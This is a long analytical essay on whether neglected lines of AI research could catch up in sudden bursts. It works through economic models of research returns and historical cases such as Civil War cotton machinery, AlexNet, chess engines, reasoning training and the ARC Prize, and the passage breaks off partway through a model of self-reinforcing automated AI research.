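Some research takes months no matter what tools people use. To find out whether a new training method still works in a very large model, a laboratory may have to train the large model. A set of machines running experiments one after another for a year would give an automated researcher 2,190 results to learn from if each experiment took four hours, but only four results if each took three months.

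Tests of long tasks are scarce for the same reason. METR found that Mythos Preview could handle software tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, but said this was close to the longest it could measure without new tasks. Someone has to write each new task, and skilled people have to spend days or weeks doing it to show how long it takes. OpenAI's records of real work partly avoid this problem. These records show that in the six months before OpenAI's report, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

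The shortage of long tests looks like a measurement gap that more money could fill, while the shortage of long training experience seems to reflect how expensive that experience is to produce. A laboratory might find a shortcut, such as a way to predict the result of a large experiment from several small ones, but researchers already work hard on such predictions because they save a lot of money. There could still be an overlooked gain here, but that seems unlikely because companies with enormous computing bills have good reason to look for it.

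### A simpler method that nobody has found

Steven Byrnes predicts a simple, brain-like kind of AI. If he is right, the neglected work is outside language models. He points out that people use the cortex to learn physics, programming and rocket design, none of which existed while the brain was evolving. The cortex therefore can't have evolved a separate mechanism for each, so it must have a general way of learning new subjects.

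Lock-in to deep learning makes it more plausible that researchers have missed such a method. Sutskever's point about the transformer also supports this possibility, since a small group could test the right idea if it had one.

But if a few dozen chips are enough, thousands of academics and students could also have made the discovery, and most of them don't have to follow the laboratories' priorities. Byrnes's defenders could say that only a little of the money spent on the long study of the cortex went towards finding a learning method, because most neuroscientists study other things, such as disease or the behaviour of single cells. That may be right, but it is hard to tell whether a problem has been neglected or whether everybody who tried to solve it has failed.

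The cortex example also supports a weaker claim than he needs. It shows that a general learning method exists, but a person takes about twenty years to become a researcher, with help from a body, teachers and inborn drives. Engineers who found the basic method might still have to develop substitutes for all of these. The transformer is a simple design too, but turning it into a useful product took years of work on data, chips and training methods.

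METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, which counts against the view that the current method will stall soon. If language models keep taking over research work, they could search for the simpler method themselves and may find it first. Its discovery would then be a product of automated AI research instead of an alternative to it.

Byrnes could still be right, and the possibility deserves more attention than its current share of funding suggests. But it gives little support to premise 3. The neglected research would be the search for a brain-like learning method, and putting more effort into automating the research that laboratories do now wouldn't close that gap.

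### Is premise 3 true?

The premise that automated AI research is neglected has been false for the field as a whole since at least 2025. Even billions of dollars a year might be too little if the returns are high enough. But heavy spending also produces products, test scores and company reports, so any resulting gap wouldn't be hidden in the way the argument requires.

The claim that parts of AI research are neglected is harder to reject. Choosing research questions and judging results that are hard to check both lag well behind coding, and the economic theories predict that companies will reach them late. These parts therefore quite likely get somewhat less effort than they should. But a burst of progress would also require that a short spell of extra work could bring a large gain, and nothing published so far shows that it could. The figures mostly describe how laboratories use their models,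 so they can't show how many people are trying to teach those models better judgement or how quickly that work is succeeding.

Laboratories can also move resources quickly once they have a reason. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted research on its Astra models to more secure systems because of concerns about their hacking ability. In the following week, it used 59.2% less computing power for *reinforcement learning*, or training by trial and reward, on models of that class. It used 17.2% more on other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. The researchers were switching between familiar kinds of work, which is much easier than starting an unfamiliar one. Still, if a laboratory found that better judgement was easy to achieve, a lack of computing power or a slow grant committee wouldn't delay it for years.

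The areas of automated AI research that now seem to get little effort are also becoming easier to notice. When models could barely write code, few people had reason to care whether they could choose a good experiment. Now that agents produce more work than their users can read, the people who run the laboratories face the shortage of judgement every day. An overhang in judgement could have formed while researchers focused on coding, but this is one of the first places laboratories would look for one.

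## How fast a neglected line of research catches up

If a laboratory found that it had neglected an area of AI research, it could move people and chips there within weeks. Premise 4 of the case for a hidden overhang is that large gains would then come quickly. A simple model shows how that could happen, and a few historical cases give some idea of how often it does.

### Burst and fade

Suppose that a technology's performance, *A*, depends only on the total effort that people have ever put into it, *C*:

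*A* = *C*^r

Here *r* is the returns to research. If *r* is 1, doubling the total effort doubles performance. If *r* is 2, it quadruples performance, and if *r* is 0.5, performance doubles only when total effort quadruples.

If a line of research has an *r* of 1, 10 researcher-years of past work and one person working on it, that person will need ten years to double its performance. If 90 people work on it instead, the total will go from 10 researcher-years to 100 in a year, and performance will improve tenfold. But the next tenfold improvement requires a total of 1,000 researcher-years, which will take the same 90 people ten more years.

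Performance grows by 90% in the second year, 47% in the third and about 10% in the eleventh. By then, 90 people are improving the technology no faster, in percentage terms, than one person did before they arrived. They still add as much each year as they did at the start, but to a much larger total.

An overhang can stay hidden in this model because someone forecasting from the lone researcher's results would have expected growth of about 10% in the year that performance rose tenfold. The size of the jump depends on how large the new effort is compared with all the effort so far, so the same 90 people would improve a line with 10,000 researcher-years behind it by only 0.9% in their first year.

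A burst of progress doesn't necessarily make a line of research useful, though. Suppose a rival method has the same *r* and 1,000 researcher-years behind it. After a year of rapid progress, the 90 newcomers' method would still have only a tenth of the rival's performance. They would need ten more years to reach the rival's starting level, and the rival would probably have improved by then.

### What an estimate of *r* can predict

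Economists usually estimate *r* with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

growth rate of *A* = θ × *A*^(−β) × *I*^λ,

where *I* is the research effort at a given time and θ is a constant. The number β measures how much harder improvements become as performance rises. The number λ measures how much progress speeds up when more people work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many people make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results.

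The returns to research, *r*, are λ divided by β. When effort and performance both grow steadily, *r* also equals the growth rate of performance divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if effort grows by 10% a year and performance by 12.5%, *r* is 1.25. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 1.25 as a typical value for software, based on Erdil and colleagues' estimates for areas such as computer vision and chess. With an *r* of 1.25, the tenfold increase in total effort would improve performance about 18-fold.

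But the example with 90 people also assumes that λ is 1, which is generous. Erdil and colleagues cite a review of earlier estimates that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort at any one time. For software, *GATE* uses a λ of 0.4 in one calculation and 0.14 in another. With a λ of 0.4, 90 people do the work of about six.

An *r* of 1 could mean that λ and β are both 1, or that both are 0.4. The two cases look the same while effort grows steadily, but they respond very differently to a sudden influx of researchers. Suppose again that one person would take ten years to double a line's performance. If λ and β are both 0.4, putting 90 people on it improves performance only about 1.6-fold in the first year, and a tenfold improvement takes nearly eight years. So *r* alone is not enough to predict the size of a burst. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham,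 Althoff and colleagues (2026) use the ratio of growth rates to estimate *r* for AI, but they don't expect it to hold if AI starts to accelerate its own development.

Their survey of the data also shows how uncertain *r* is for AI. One estimate is that each year developers need only a third as much computing power as the year before to reach the same result in the main stage of training. Another, which covers the whole development process, is that they need only a tenth as much. If research effort tripled every year, *r* would be 1 on the first estimate and 2.1 on the second. A tenfold increase in total effort would then improve performance either 10-fold or about 125-fold. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that existing estimates are probably too high, because computing power grew quickly over the same years and may have caused some of the progress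 that the estimates attribute to research.

It can also be hard to decide whose effort to count, and Erdil and colleagues point out that the choice matters most when a field is new. Suppose the lone researcher had drawn on 90 researcher-years of relevant work in neighbouring fields. The true total would be 100 researcher-years, and 90 newcomers would improve performance 1.9-fold in their first year instead of tenfold. A group of economists had to give up on studying the price of artificial light because they couldn't work out how much research to include. Work on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all made light cheaper.

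Neighbouring fields can also make a burst larger than the model predicts. Jet engines from aircraft transformed the land speed record, and neural networks built for video helped researchers read the Herculaneum scrolls. Both efforts drew on years of work already done elsewhere. A new idea can have a similar effect without much new effort. The open-source chess program Stockfish improved fairly gradually from 2013 to 2024, except for a jump in 2020 when its developers added neural networks.

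### British mills and Indian cotton

The American Civil War is an unusually clear case of inventors suddenly changing direction. In 1860 the Southern states supplied 77% of Britain's raw cotton and India supplied 17%. After the war began in April 1861, the Union navy blockaded Southern ports, and by 1862 India's share had risen to 74%. *Necessity is the Mother of Invention* (Hanlon, 2014) uses British patent records to study how inventors responded.

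Indian cotton was hard to prepare for spinning. Its small seeds clung to the fibres, and American gins, the machines that remove seeds, tended to cut the fibres. Middlemen added dirt and salt water to make the cotton heavier. Mills therefore needed better gins, better openers and scutchers to loosen and clean the compressed cotton, and better carding machines to take out more of the dirt.

Before the war, these machines accounted for about 4% to 6% of the patents for preparing and spinning cotton that Hanlon examined. Their share rose above 15% during the war, peaked in 1863 and was back to 6% by 1867. Patents for the three kinds of machine roughly tripled relative to patents for 19 other kinds of preparing and spinning technology. Patents that owners paid to renew after three years rose at least as much, so the increase probably wasn't just in trivial ideas. Hanlon is less certain about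 the renewal result because he had only a few kinds of machine to compare.

Inventors improved the familiar machines first. Patents for carding machines rose earliest, partly because engineers could modify machines that mills already owned. Dobson & Barlow, a large manufacturer, received 53 wartime orders to alter at least 1,085 carding machines. Patents for gins peaked later, in 1863 and 1864. A new gin was often an entirely new machine, and British companies had little experience of making them. Dobson & Barlow seems to have made none before the war, but then used four successive designs in four years.

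The new machines worked better, but not dramatically. Hanlon estimates that in 1862 mills lost about 22% of the weight of Indian cotton as waste, compared with 9.6% for other cotton. By 1866 to 1868, they were losing 15.5% to 17.9% of the Indian cotton, so they had closed between a third and a half of the gap. Some of the remaining waste was dirt that no machine could have turned into yarn. These figures also leave out other productivity gains, such as any labour the machines saved.

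Prices suggest that the improvements mattered to buyers. As Indian cotton became more plentiful relative to American cotton, its relative price first fell, as expected. But it began to recover in October 1862, returned to its pre-war level in 1863, and stayed at or above that level into the 1870s, although Indian cotton remained relatively abundant. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton had also become more plentiful relative to American cotton, but there was too little of either to attract many inventors. The relative prices of both mostly stayed low.

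Acemoglu's model allows for such a rebound if the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of cotton is above 2. The only earlier estimate Hanlon cites is 1.96, and his own is above 5.5 but imprecise. The recovery also began before inventors had patented most of the new gins. Hanlon attributes this early start to merchants, who could store cotton for up to a year and knew better machines were coming. He accepts that some of the innovation may have come from mills and manufacturers learning on the job, rather than from inventors responding to a larger market.

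The case supports the part of premise 4 about speed. Inventors changed direction within about a year, and mills saw measurable results within about five years. But it doesn't show that anyone had neglected Indian cotton before 1861, since American cotton was cheap and easier to use. The reason the burst faded is also unclear. Patents peaked two years before the war ended, which may mean that the easy ideas were running out, as Popp argued about energy. Inventors may also have expected American cotton to return.

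### Jumps in things that nobody aims at

If neglected lines tend to catch up in bursts, measures that nobody is trying to improve should jump more often than measures that people care about. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020) provides some evidence for this. It covers 38 trends, from building height to the temperature at which materials superconduct.

AI Impacts measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a measure had been rising by two units a year, stood at 600 five years ago and is now at 800. It has made 100 years of progress in five, so AI Impacts counts a discontinuity of 95 years. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that ten events caused jumps of more than a century that stood out clearly from the earlier trend. They include the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight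 across the Atlantic and the first nuclear weapons.

Sixteen of the trends were "product features", qualities that are good to have but aren't the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. These trends averaged 4.6 discontinuities of ten years or more, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Six trends that came closer to a product's purpose, such as how much cotton a worker could gin in a day, averaged 0.3. We would expect this pattern if progress is smoother when people aim at it directly.

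But many of the jumps were not worth much. In 1918 the German army's Paris Gun sent shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record that AI Impacts knew of was about one mile. The height was a by-product of shelling Paris from 75 miles away. Grace suggests such a gun may have been feasible for some time, but nobody had a good reason to build one. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. These cases differ from a neglected line of research because the low effort beforehand was probably justified.

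Superconductors, materials that conduct electricity with no resistance when they are cold enough, are a better match. Between 1911 and 1986, the highest known temperature for superconductivity rose slowly to around 30 kelvins (30 degrees above absolute zero). Physicists thought a 1957 theory ruled out anything much higher, which gave them a reason not to look. Then two researchers who had switched from metal alloys to ceramics found a ceramic that superconducted at around 30 kelvins. Others rushed to test similar materials, and by 1988 the record was about 125 kelvins. But in 1985 nobody could have known that extra effort on ceramics would lead to such rapid progress.

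A measure of progress can also jump when no research has been neglected. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The first aeroplane to cross nonstop, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest ocean liner. Similarly, scores on a test that requires an AI system to complete a whole research project could rise little until the system acquires the last skill it needs, and then jump.

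The difference between 4.6 and 0.7 is weaker evidence than it looks. AI Impacts mostly chose trends that it expected to contain jumps, and it describes its results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are. Product features are often easy to measure, so their jumps are easier to find. Some of the trends also overlap. At least 37 of the 88 discontinuities come from two measures of the size of Royal Navy warships and four measures of the height of structures. Grace leaves for future work the question of whether trends have fewer jumps when more effort goes directly into improving them. The two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had no jumps of ten years or more, even when the influential neural network AlexNet arrived.

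The data also fit poorly with the second half of the model, in which a burst of progress fades. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace infers that a jump makes further fast progress more likely, although she calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvins a year before the jump and 5.7 a year afterwards. There are exceptions, such as the great pyramids of Egypt, after which nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years.

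This could fit the model if success attracts more researchers. In the worked example, performance would keep improving tenfold each year if the line had 900 researchers in the second year and 9,000 in the third. Few fields can hire that fast, though AI systems that do research might supply some of the growth as they improve.

### The cost of changing fields

The worked example also assumes that the 90 newcomers are immediately as good as the person already there. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, tested this kind of assumption on 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents. They found that impact fell steeply as a paper or patent moved further from its authors' earlier work, an effect they call the *pivot penalty*. It appears in nearly every field and at every stage of a career, and it has grown over the past five decades. Inventors who moved further also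 had less success in the market.

Scientists might change fields because their old work was going badly, which would make the change look more harmful than it was. Hill and colleagues therefore also studied unexpected events that pushed or pulled researchers into new topics, including the covid-19 pandemic. Times Higher Education's *Scientists face ‘pivot penalty’ for changing research focus* (2025) reports that papers by researchers who switched to covid were 61% less likely to be among the 5% most cited than similar papers from the same period whose authors hadn't switched. If the usual chance is 5%, that leaves about 2%. Covid papers in general appeared in better journals than they otherwise would have, but this didn't make up for the penalty.

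Part of the penalty may come from how other people judge newcomers. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants to doctoral programmes already faced a penalty for changing discipline, and that it was about three quarters smaller for those with a recommendation from someone who published in the new field. Admissions committees may have trusted these applicants more, but the applicants may also have known more about the field.

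If each of the 90 newcomers got 61% less done than an experienced researcher, together they would do the work of about 35 experienced researchers, and performance would improve 4.5-fold in the first year instead of tenfold. The table also shows the results if the newcomers get in each other's way, with λ at 0.4. In every row, *r* is 1 and one person would have taken ten years to double performance.

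| Assumption about the 90 newcomers | Improvement in the first year | Time to improve tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Fully productive, no crowding | 10-fold | 1 year |
| Pivot penalty of 61% | 4.5-fold | 2.6 years |
| Crowding | 1.6-fold | 7.8 years |
| Pivot penalty and crowding | 1.4-fold | 11.4 years |

The rows with a pivot penalty are only a rough guide, because a paper's chance of being highly cited is an imperfect measure of its authors' progress. These rows also assume that newcomers never improve. If the penalty disappeared after the first year and there was no crowding, performance would improve tenfold in about 1.6 years. Some newcomers do very well from the start, as Azoulay and colleagues found in fields that had lost a star scientist. The British engineers also mostly stayed close to what they knew. They improved carding machines quickly but took longer to improve gins, which were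 less familiar.

### Researchers that can be copied

An AI laboratory could avoid much of the pivot penalty if AI systems did the work. Ninety people who change fields each have to learn the new one, but a laboratory could train one model for the new line of research and run 90 copies of it. The copies also wouldn't need a supervisor's recommendation or a good citation record, although somebody would still have to decide that their experiments deserved computing power.

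Learning the new field could still be difficult. A neglected line of research is likely to have few papers, worked examples and tests, so developers would have little to train the model on. Any gap in the model's knowledge would then appear in all 90 copies, whereas people from 90 different projects would at least bring different experience.

Copies might also suffer more from crowding, because researchers with identical training are likely to suggest similar experiments. A laboratory could reduce duplication by giving each copy a different task and sharing every result immediately, which is easier with software than with people. But in the table, crowding delays the tenfold improvement much more than the pivot penalty does. If λ were 0.3 for copies instead of 0.4, a line with an *r* of 1 would take about 11 years to improve tenfold, almost as long as it would with 90 people who faced both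 crowding and the pivot penalty.

The copies would also compete for chips. Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that better researchers can't make up for a shortage of computing power. If so, a laboratory that moved 90 copies into a neglected line would also have to move a lot of computing power there, and the speed of the catch-up would depend mainly on how many useful experiments the laboratory could run at once.

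## Cases in AI where overlooked methods gave quick gains

Most AI researchers ignored some methods for years and then took them up quickly. These cases are a closer test of premise 4, that gains come fast when effort moves into a neglected line of research, than cotton gins or superconductors. But computers, datasets and models were all improving while these methods were neglected, so the new attention may explain only part of the gains.

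### Neural networks and AlexNet

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a neural network to read handwritten digits from American zip codes, using a design that people who train networks today would recognize. Yet for much of the next two decades, image-recognition researchers generally preferred other methods and saw little use in very large image collections. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* quotes Fei-Fei Li, who led the work on the ImageNet collection, as saying that before ImageNet "people did not believe in data". Few researchers paid ImageNet much attention in the first couple of years after its 2009 release.

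A yearly contest to label ImageNet's photographs began in 2010. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, every team got at least 25% of the images wrong in both 2010 and 2011. In 2012, a team from the University of Toronto entered a neural network called AlexNet, which got 16.4% wrong, while every other team still got at least 25% wrong. Most of the field soon switched to neural networks.

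AI Impacts counts the jump as three years of progress at the earlier pace, measured by the plain error rate. But cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% is harder than cutting it from 50% to 49%, so AI Impacts also tried two measures that account for this, which gave four and six years. All three results are below its ten-year threshold for a discontinuity. The earlier trend covered only two years, which is too little data to tell whether it was a straight line or a curve. A longer record could have made the jump look much larger or much smaller.

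Researchers could not have built AlexNet in the early 1990s, even if neural networks had received more attention. LeCun's network had fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers and took three days to train on a workstation. AlexNet had about 60 million, and its developers needed both fast graphics chips and ImageNet to train it. AlexNet came about three years after both became available. Specialists had some warning, because a network called DanNet had already won smaller image-recognition contests in 2011. Its builders had to understand graphics chips in detail to make it fast enough. The overlooked method did bring a quick gain, but for most of the time it was out of favour, it couldn't have worked nearly as well.

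### A 1989 network with later methods

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's network to find out how much better it could have been. Training took 90 seconds on his laptop, about 3,000 times faster than in 1989. He then added later methods one after another, keeping the same number of training images, and counted the mistakes on 2,007 test digits.

| Change, added to those above it | Mistakes |
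|---|---|
| None (the rebuilt 1989 network) | 82 |
| Measure errors differently during training | 87 |
| Use a newer training algorithm | 72 |
| Shift the training images by up to one pixel, and train for longer | 43 |
| Switch off some neurons at random during training, and use a simpler type of neuron | 32 |

These changes removed about 60% of the mistakes. They would have lengthened the original training from three days to almost twelve, which LeCun's team could have managed in 1989. Shifting the images produced more than half of the improvement, and Karpathy confirmed that longer training alone did little. Image shifting looks like an overhang, since somebody could have tried it in a week. The other changes depended on ideas that took researchers years to develop.

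The exact numbers are a little uncertain. The original images seem to be lost, so Karpathy made a substitute from a similar collection, and his copy of the old network made 82 mistakes where the 1989 paper reported 102. He also tested every change on the same set of digits, which may make the improvement look slightly larger than it was.

The easy gains soon ran out. A miniature version of a modern vision transformer couldn't match the older design. Training on seven times as many images cut the errors to 24, and Karpathy concluded that going much further would take a larger network and therefore a faster computer. Better methods would have helped the 1989 network read digits more accurately, but they wouldn't have brought the deep learning breakthrough of 2012 forward by twenty years.

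### Modern chess programs on old computers

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 using 480 special-purpose chess chips. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Michael Hippke asked whether an ordinary computer of the time could have played as well with better software. He made Stockfish 8, a much later program, search fewer positions per move to simulate a slower machine, and estimated its strength from thousands of games. He initially estimated that Stockfish would have matched Kasparov on a home computer from 1994.

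A year later, Hippke corrected this estimate in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. He had inferred Stockfish's speed on old machines from general measures of processor speed. Using measurements of Stockfish itself, he moved the date to 1997. Chess programs of the day did not reach Kasparov's level on home computers until about 2006, so better software would have been worth roughly ten years of hardware progress.

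The advantage shrinks on very slow machines, because no program can play well if it can examine only a few positions. In Hippke's tests, halving the computing power lowered Stockfish's rating by 14 points at the fast end and 335 at the slow end. Leela Chess Zero, which relies on a neural network, performed worse on old hardware and needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish to reach the same level. Some later methods would therefore have been a poor choice for the computers of the 1990s, even if somebody had thought of them.

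Hippke also ran the reverse test in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. He found that the 2013 version of Stockfish needed 32 times as much computing power to match the 2021 version, while good home processors had become only about eight times faster. He attributed 50% to 70% of the total gain to better software, though he tested only short games. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider made a similar comparison for programs that solve logic puzzles with many interlocking conditions. They found that better algorithms contributed at least as much as better hardware over two decades.

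The ten-year gap is weaker support for premise 4 than it sounds, because programmers closed it gradually, through many small improvements, and AI Impacts found no discontinuity in chess ratings. Programmers also needed later computers to find some of those improvements, since Stockfish's developers test changes by having versions of the program play thousands of quick games. On Hippke's figures, a day of such games on a fast 2021 processor would have taken a 1999 home computer about a year and a half. A short effort probably couldn't have produced Stockfish in 1997, and much of the gap was therefore not an overhang.

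### Training language models to reason

Reasoning training is the best recent test of Ngo's view that a whole field can miss a simple idea for years. A developer gives a language model a maths or programming problem, has it write many attempts, and checks the answers automatically. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of attempt that succeeded.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) introduced o1, the first prominent model of this kind. On the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each. OpenAI's figures for its earlier model GPT-4o range from 9% to 12%. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had similar scores to o1.

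Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* gives a central estimate that GPT-4o would have needed about ten times as much computing power for ordinary training to match its reasoning successors, with a range from one to a hundred times. The actual increase in computing power used for training was probably under 20%. About half of the gain seems to come from the models spending longer on each question, which costs money every time. Roughly 10% of the tests Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement.

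The computing power used to train leading models has been growing about fourfold a year, so a tenfold gain equals around 1.7 years of that growth, and a hundredfold gain around 3.3 years. Counting other improvements in training methods would make these figures smaller. So even one of the most important recent advances in AI put the field only a few years ahead on the tests where it helped most.

Spending also followed the pattern of fast growth followed by a slowdown. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that R1's reinforcement learning cost about $1 million, a fifth as much as the model's initial training. OpenAI's o3, which came four months after o1, used ten times as much computing power, though this figure probably covers only the reasoning stage. A developer that started at $1 million and kept up that pace would be spending $1 billion within a year. Epoch AI therefore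 expected growth to slow towards the fourfold yearly rate once reasoning training caught up with the largest training runs. The estimates leave out failed experiments, which may have cost far more than the final run.

### Could reasoning training have come sooner?

*Here's something that confuses me about o1/o3*, a forum post, asks why no company did this in 2022 or early 2023. People had already discussed the idea many times, and it seemed to need no clever new design. If this account is right, companies in a highly competitive field missed a profitable opportunity for about two years, which would support Ngo's view.

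A reply to the post points out that simple ideas often take a lot of work. A researcher whose new method does badly can't easily tell whether the idea is wrong or the code has a bug. OpenAI had reportedly been working on reasoning models since 2023, so part of the delay came from development rather than neglect. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes some of the work involved. A version that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone produced text that was hard to read and mixed languages, so the company added thousands of example conversations and further rounds of training.

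Earlier models may also have been too weak. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, a batch of 16 attempts will contain at least one success about 15% of the time. If its chance is 0.01%, only about one batch in 600 will. Companies that had tried hard in 2022 might have concluded that the method didn't work. I would guess they could have had the method working perhaps a year earlier than they did, but the evidence is thin.

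### How much was already in the models

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities that a model already has, the gain was available before the training was tried. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Models with reasoning training did better on a single attempt, but base models, which hadn't had that training, caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and maths problems, a large base model solved a share about 9 percentage points higher than its trained counterpart did when both had 128 attempts.

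Lucky guesses explain little of this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to 25 school maths problems it rarely solved, and found valid reasoning in at least one answer for 24 of the problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 problems that a small model solved only after training, and found that the base model solved all 29 when given up to 64 attempts.

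If a base model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 256 attempts will almost certainly include a correct answer, but this is of limited use to a person who can't tell which attempt is right. Training that raises the chance to 50% makes the model far more useful, even though the base model could already solve the problem occasionally.

Two studies from October 2026 found that small changes to a base model's output can produce much of the gain from reinforcement learning. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) forced a base model to begin its answer with a full stop, two line breaks and the word "Okay". Its score on a standard maths test rose from 42% to 78%, while the version with reinforcement learning scored 75%. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) replaced about 4% of the words and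 word fragments in each of a base model's answers with the trained model's output, which recovered about 90% of the gain from training on AIME problems. Forcing the first word to be "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain.

Wang and colleagues traced the benefit of starting a model's answer with "Okay" to the training data. In a late stage of training, their model had read many artificial examples of step-by-step reasoning, 83% of which opened with "Okay". When they replaced that word with "chicken" throughout the data and trained the model again, an answer that began with "Chicken" scored 37.2%, up from 2.4%. The original cue already helped before this stage, so the examples don't fully explain the effect. Still, much of what looks like untapped ability in a recent base model may come from data that developers added after they knew how useful reasoning was. The effect therefore doesn't show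 that the language models of 2022 could have reasoned if given the same cue.

Reinforcement learning can also add new abilities, rather than only bring out existing ones. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that it did so when earlier training hadn't covered the task heavily and the practice problems were neither too easy nor too hard for the model. Earlier training does heavily cover ordinary maths and programming problems, which may be why Yue and colleagues saw no new ability on them.

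### The ARC Prize

ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Most of the puzzles are easy for people. The best program solved about 20% of the hidden test puzzles in 2020 and 33% by early 2024.

In June 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop, a software entrepreneur, launched the ARC Prize with more than $1 million in prize money. By the end of the year the best contest score was 55.5%, a bigger gain in six months than in the previous four years. The rules allowed each entry only a little computing power and no internet connection, which kept commercial models out. Several leading teams gave small, freely available language models a little extra training on each puzzle's examples. Money and attention probably explain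 much of the gain, although the teams also depended on language models that hadn't existed in 2019.

General-purpose models improved separately. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* says o1 had impressive scores in maths and programming but "only modest scores" on the puzzles. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on them, or 87.5% with far more computing power. The prize may have contributed to this result too, because OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public puzzles.

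A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025. The winning entry in that year's contest scored about 24%, while the best commercial models passed 50% by December. The commercial models could use much more computing power than the contest allowed, so the comparison doesn't test the methods fairly. But it suggests that the prize sped up progress on specialised solvers that need little computing power, while stronger general models achieved the highest scores.

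### What the gains needed besides attention

| Case | Did it need new computing power? | Could people see it coming? |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Yes, as well as a new dataset | Partly, from smaller contests in 2011 |
| 1989 digit network | Very little | No, only in hindsight |
| Chess software | Little to run it, but a lot to develop it | The trend was visible, but not how far it would go |
| Reasoning training | Little for the first training runs, but a lot for the base models | People discussed the idea, but not the size of the gain |
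| ARC Prize contest | Little for the entries, but a lot for the language models behind them | People knew that scores were low, but not that they would rise quickly |

Of the five cases, only the digit network could have improved a great deal with more research attention and almost no new computing power, and that case is a reconstruction by someone with 33 years of hindsight. The other four first needed faster machines or larger models. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* distinguishes methods that pay off only at large scale from those that help at any scale, such as layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range. Methods that pay off only at large scale can't leave an overhang until the computing power exists, but they can then leave a large one very quickly.

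Most of the ideas were already known. Researchers knew about neural networks in 2005 and about reinforcement learning in 2022, but they usually had no reason to expect a large gain this time until somebody tried. For premise 4, this means that a burst of progress in a neglected part of AI research is plausible, but it would probably come soon after models became good enough for the work, and it might put the field a few years ahead rather than decades.

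Even that may be too generous, since these cases are well known because they succeeded. Suppose that 50 groups each revive an old method and two of them get a large, quick gain. Most of the other 48 would publish nothing, or publish a paper that few people read. A history of the successes would then make revival look reliable, even though only 4% of the attempts worked.

In 2025, researchers revived Markov chain Monte Carlo, a mid-twentieth-century statistical method, to improve the reasoning of base models without any training. The method explores a range of possibilities by repeatedly proposing small changes and accepting some of them. The researchers used it to steer models towards answers to which they already assigned high probability. Early results on a standard maths test came close to those of reinforcement learning.

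Zhang and colleagues tried the method on three base models. It raised scores on the same standard test by 2 to 4 percentage points, which left it about 8 to 12 points behind reinforcement learning. It brought no consistent gain on the harder AIME problems, where the larger of the two models tested did worse than with ordinary sampling. The share of AIME answers that never reached a conclusion rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

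## Whether a catch-up in automated AI research would feed on itself

A better AI system can help build its successor, unlike a better cotton gin. Premise 5 of the case for a hidden overhang is that a catch-up in automated AI research would therefore speed up later research. The speed-up might eventually fade, or it might keep growing without any further push.

### Adding feedback to the model

In the simple model of catch-up, performance *A* equals *C*^r, where *C* is all the research effort so far and *r* is the returns to research. If AI systems running on a fixed stock of chips do all the research, *A* can stand for how much research those chips can do, so each year's effort is proportional to *A*.

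1. When *C* grows by 1%, *A* grows by about *r*%. The growth rate of *A* is therefore *r* times the year's effort, divided by *C*.
2. The year's effort is proportional to *A*, and *C* equals *A*^(1/r).
3. Growth is therefore proportional to *A*/*A*^(1/r), which is *A*^(1 − 1/r).

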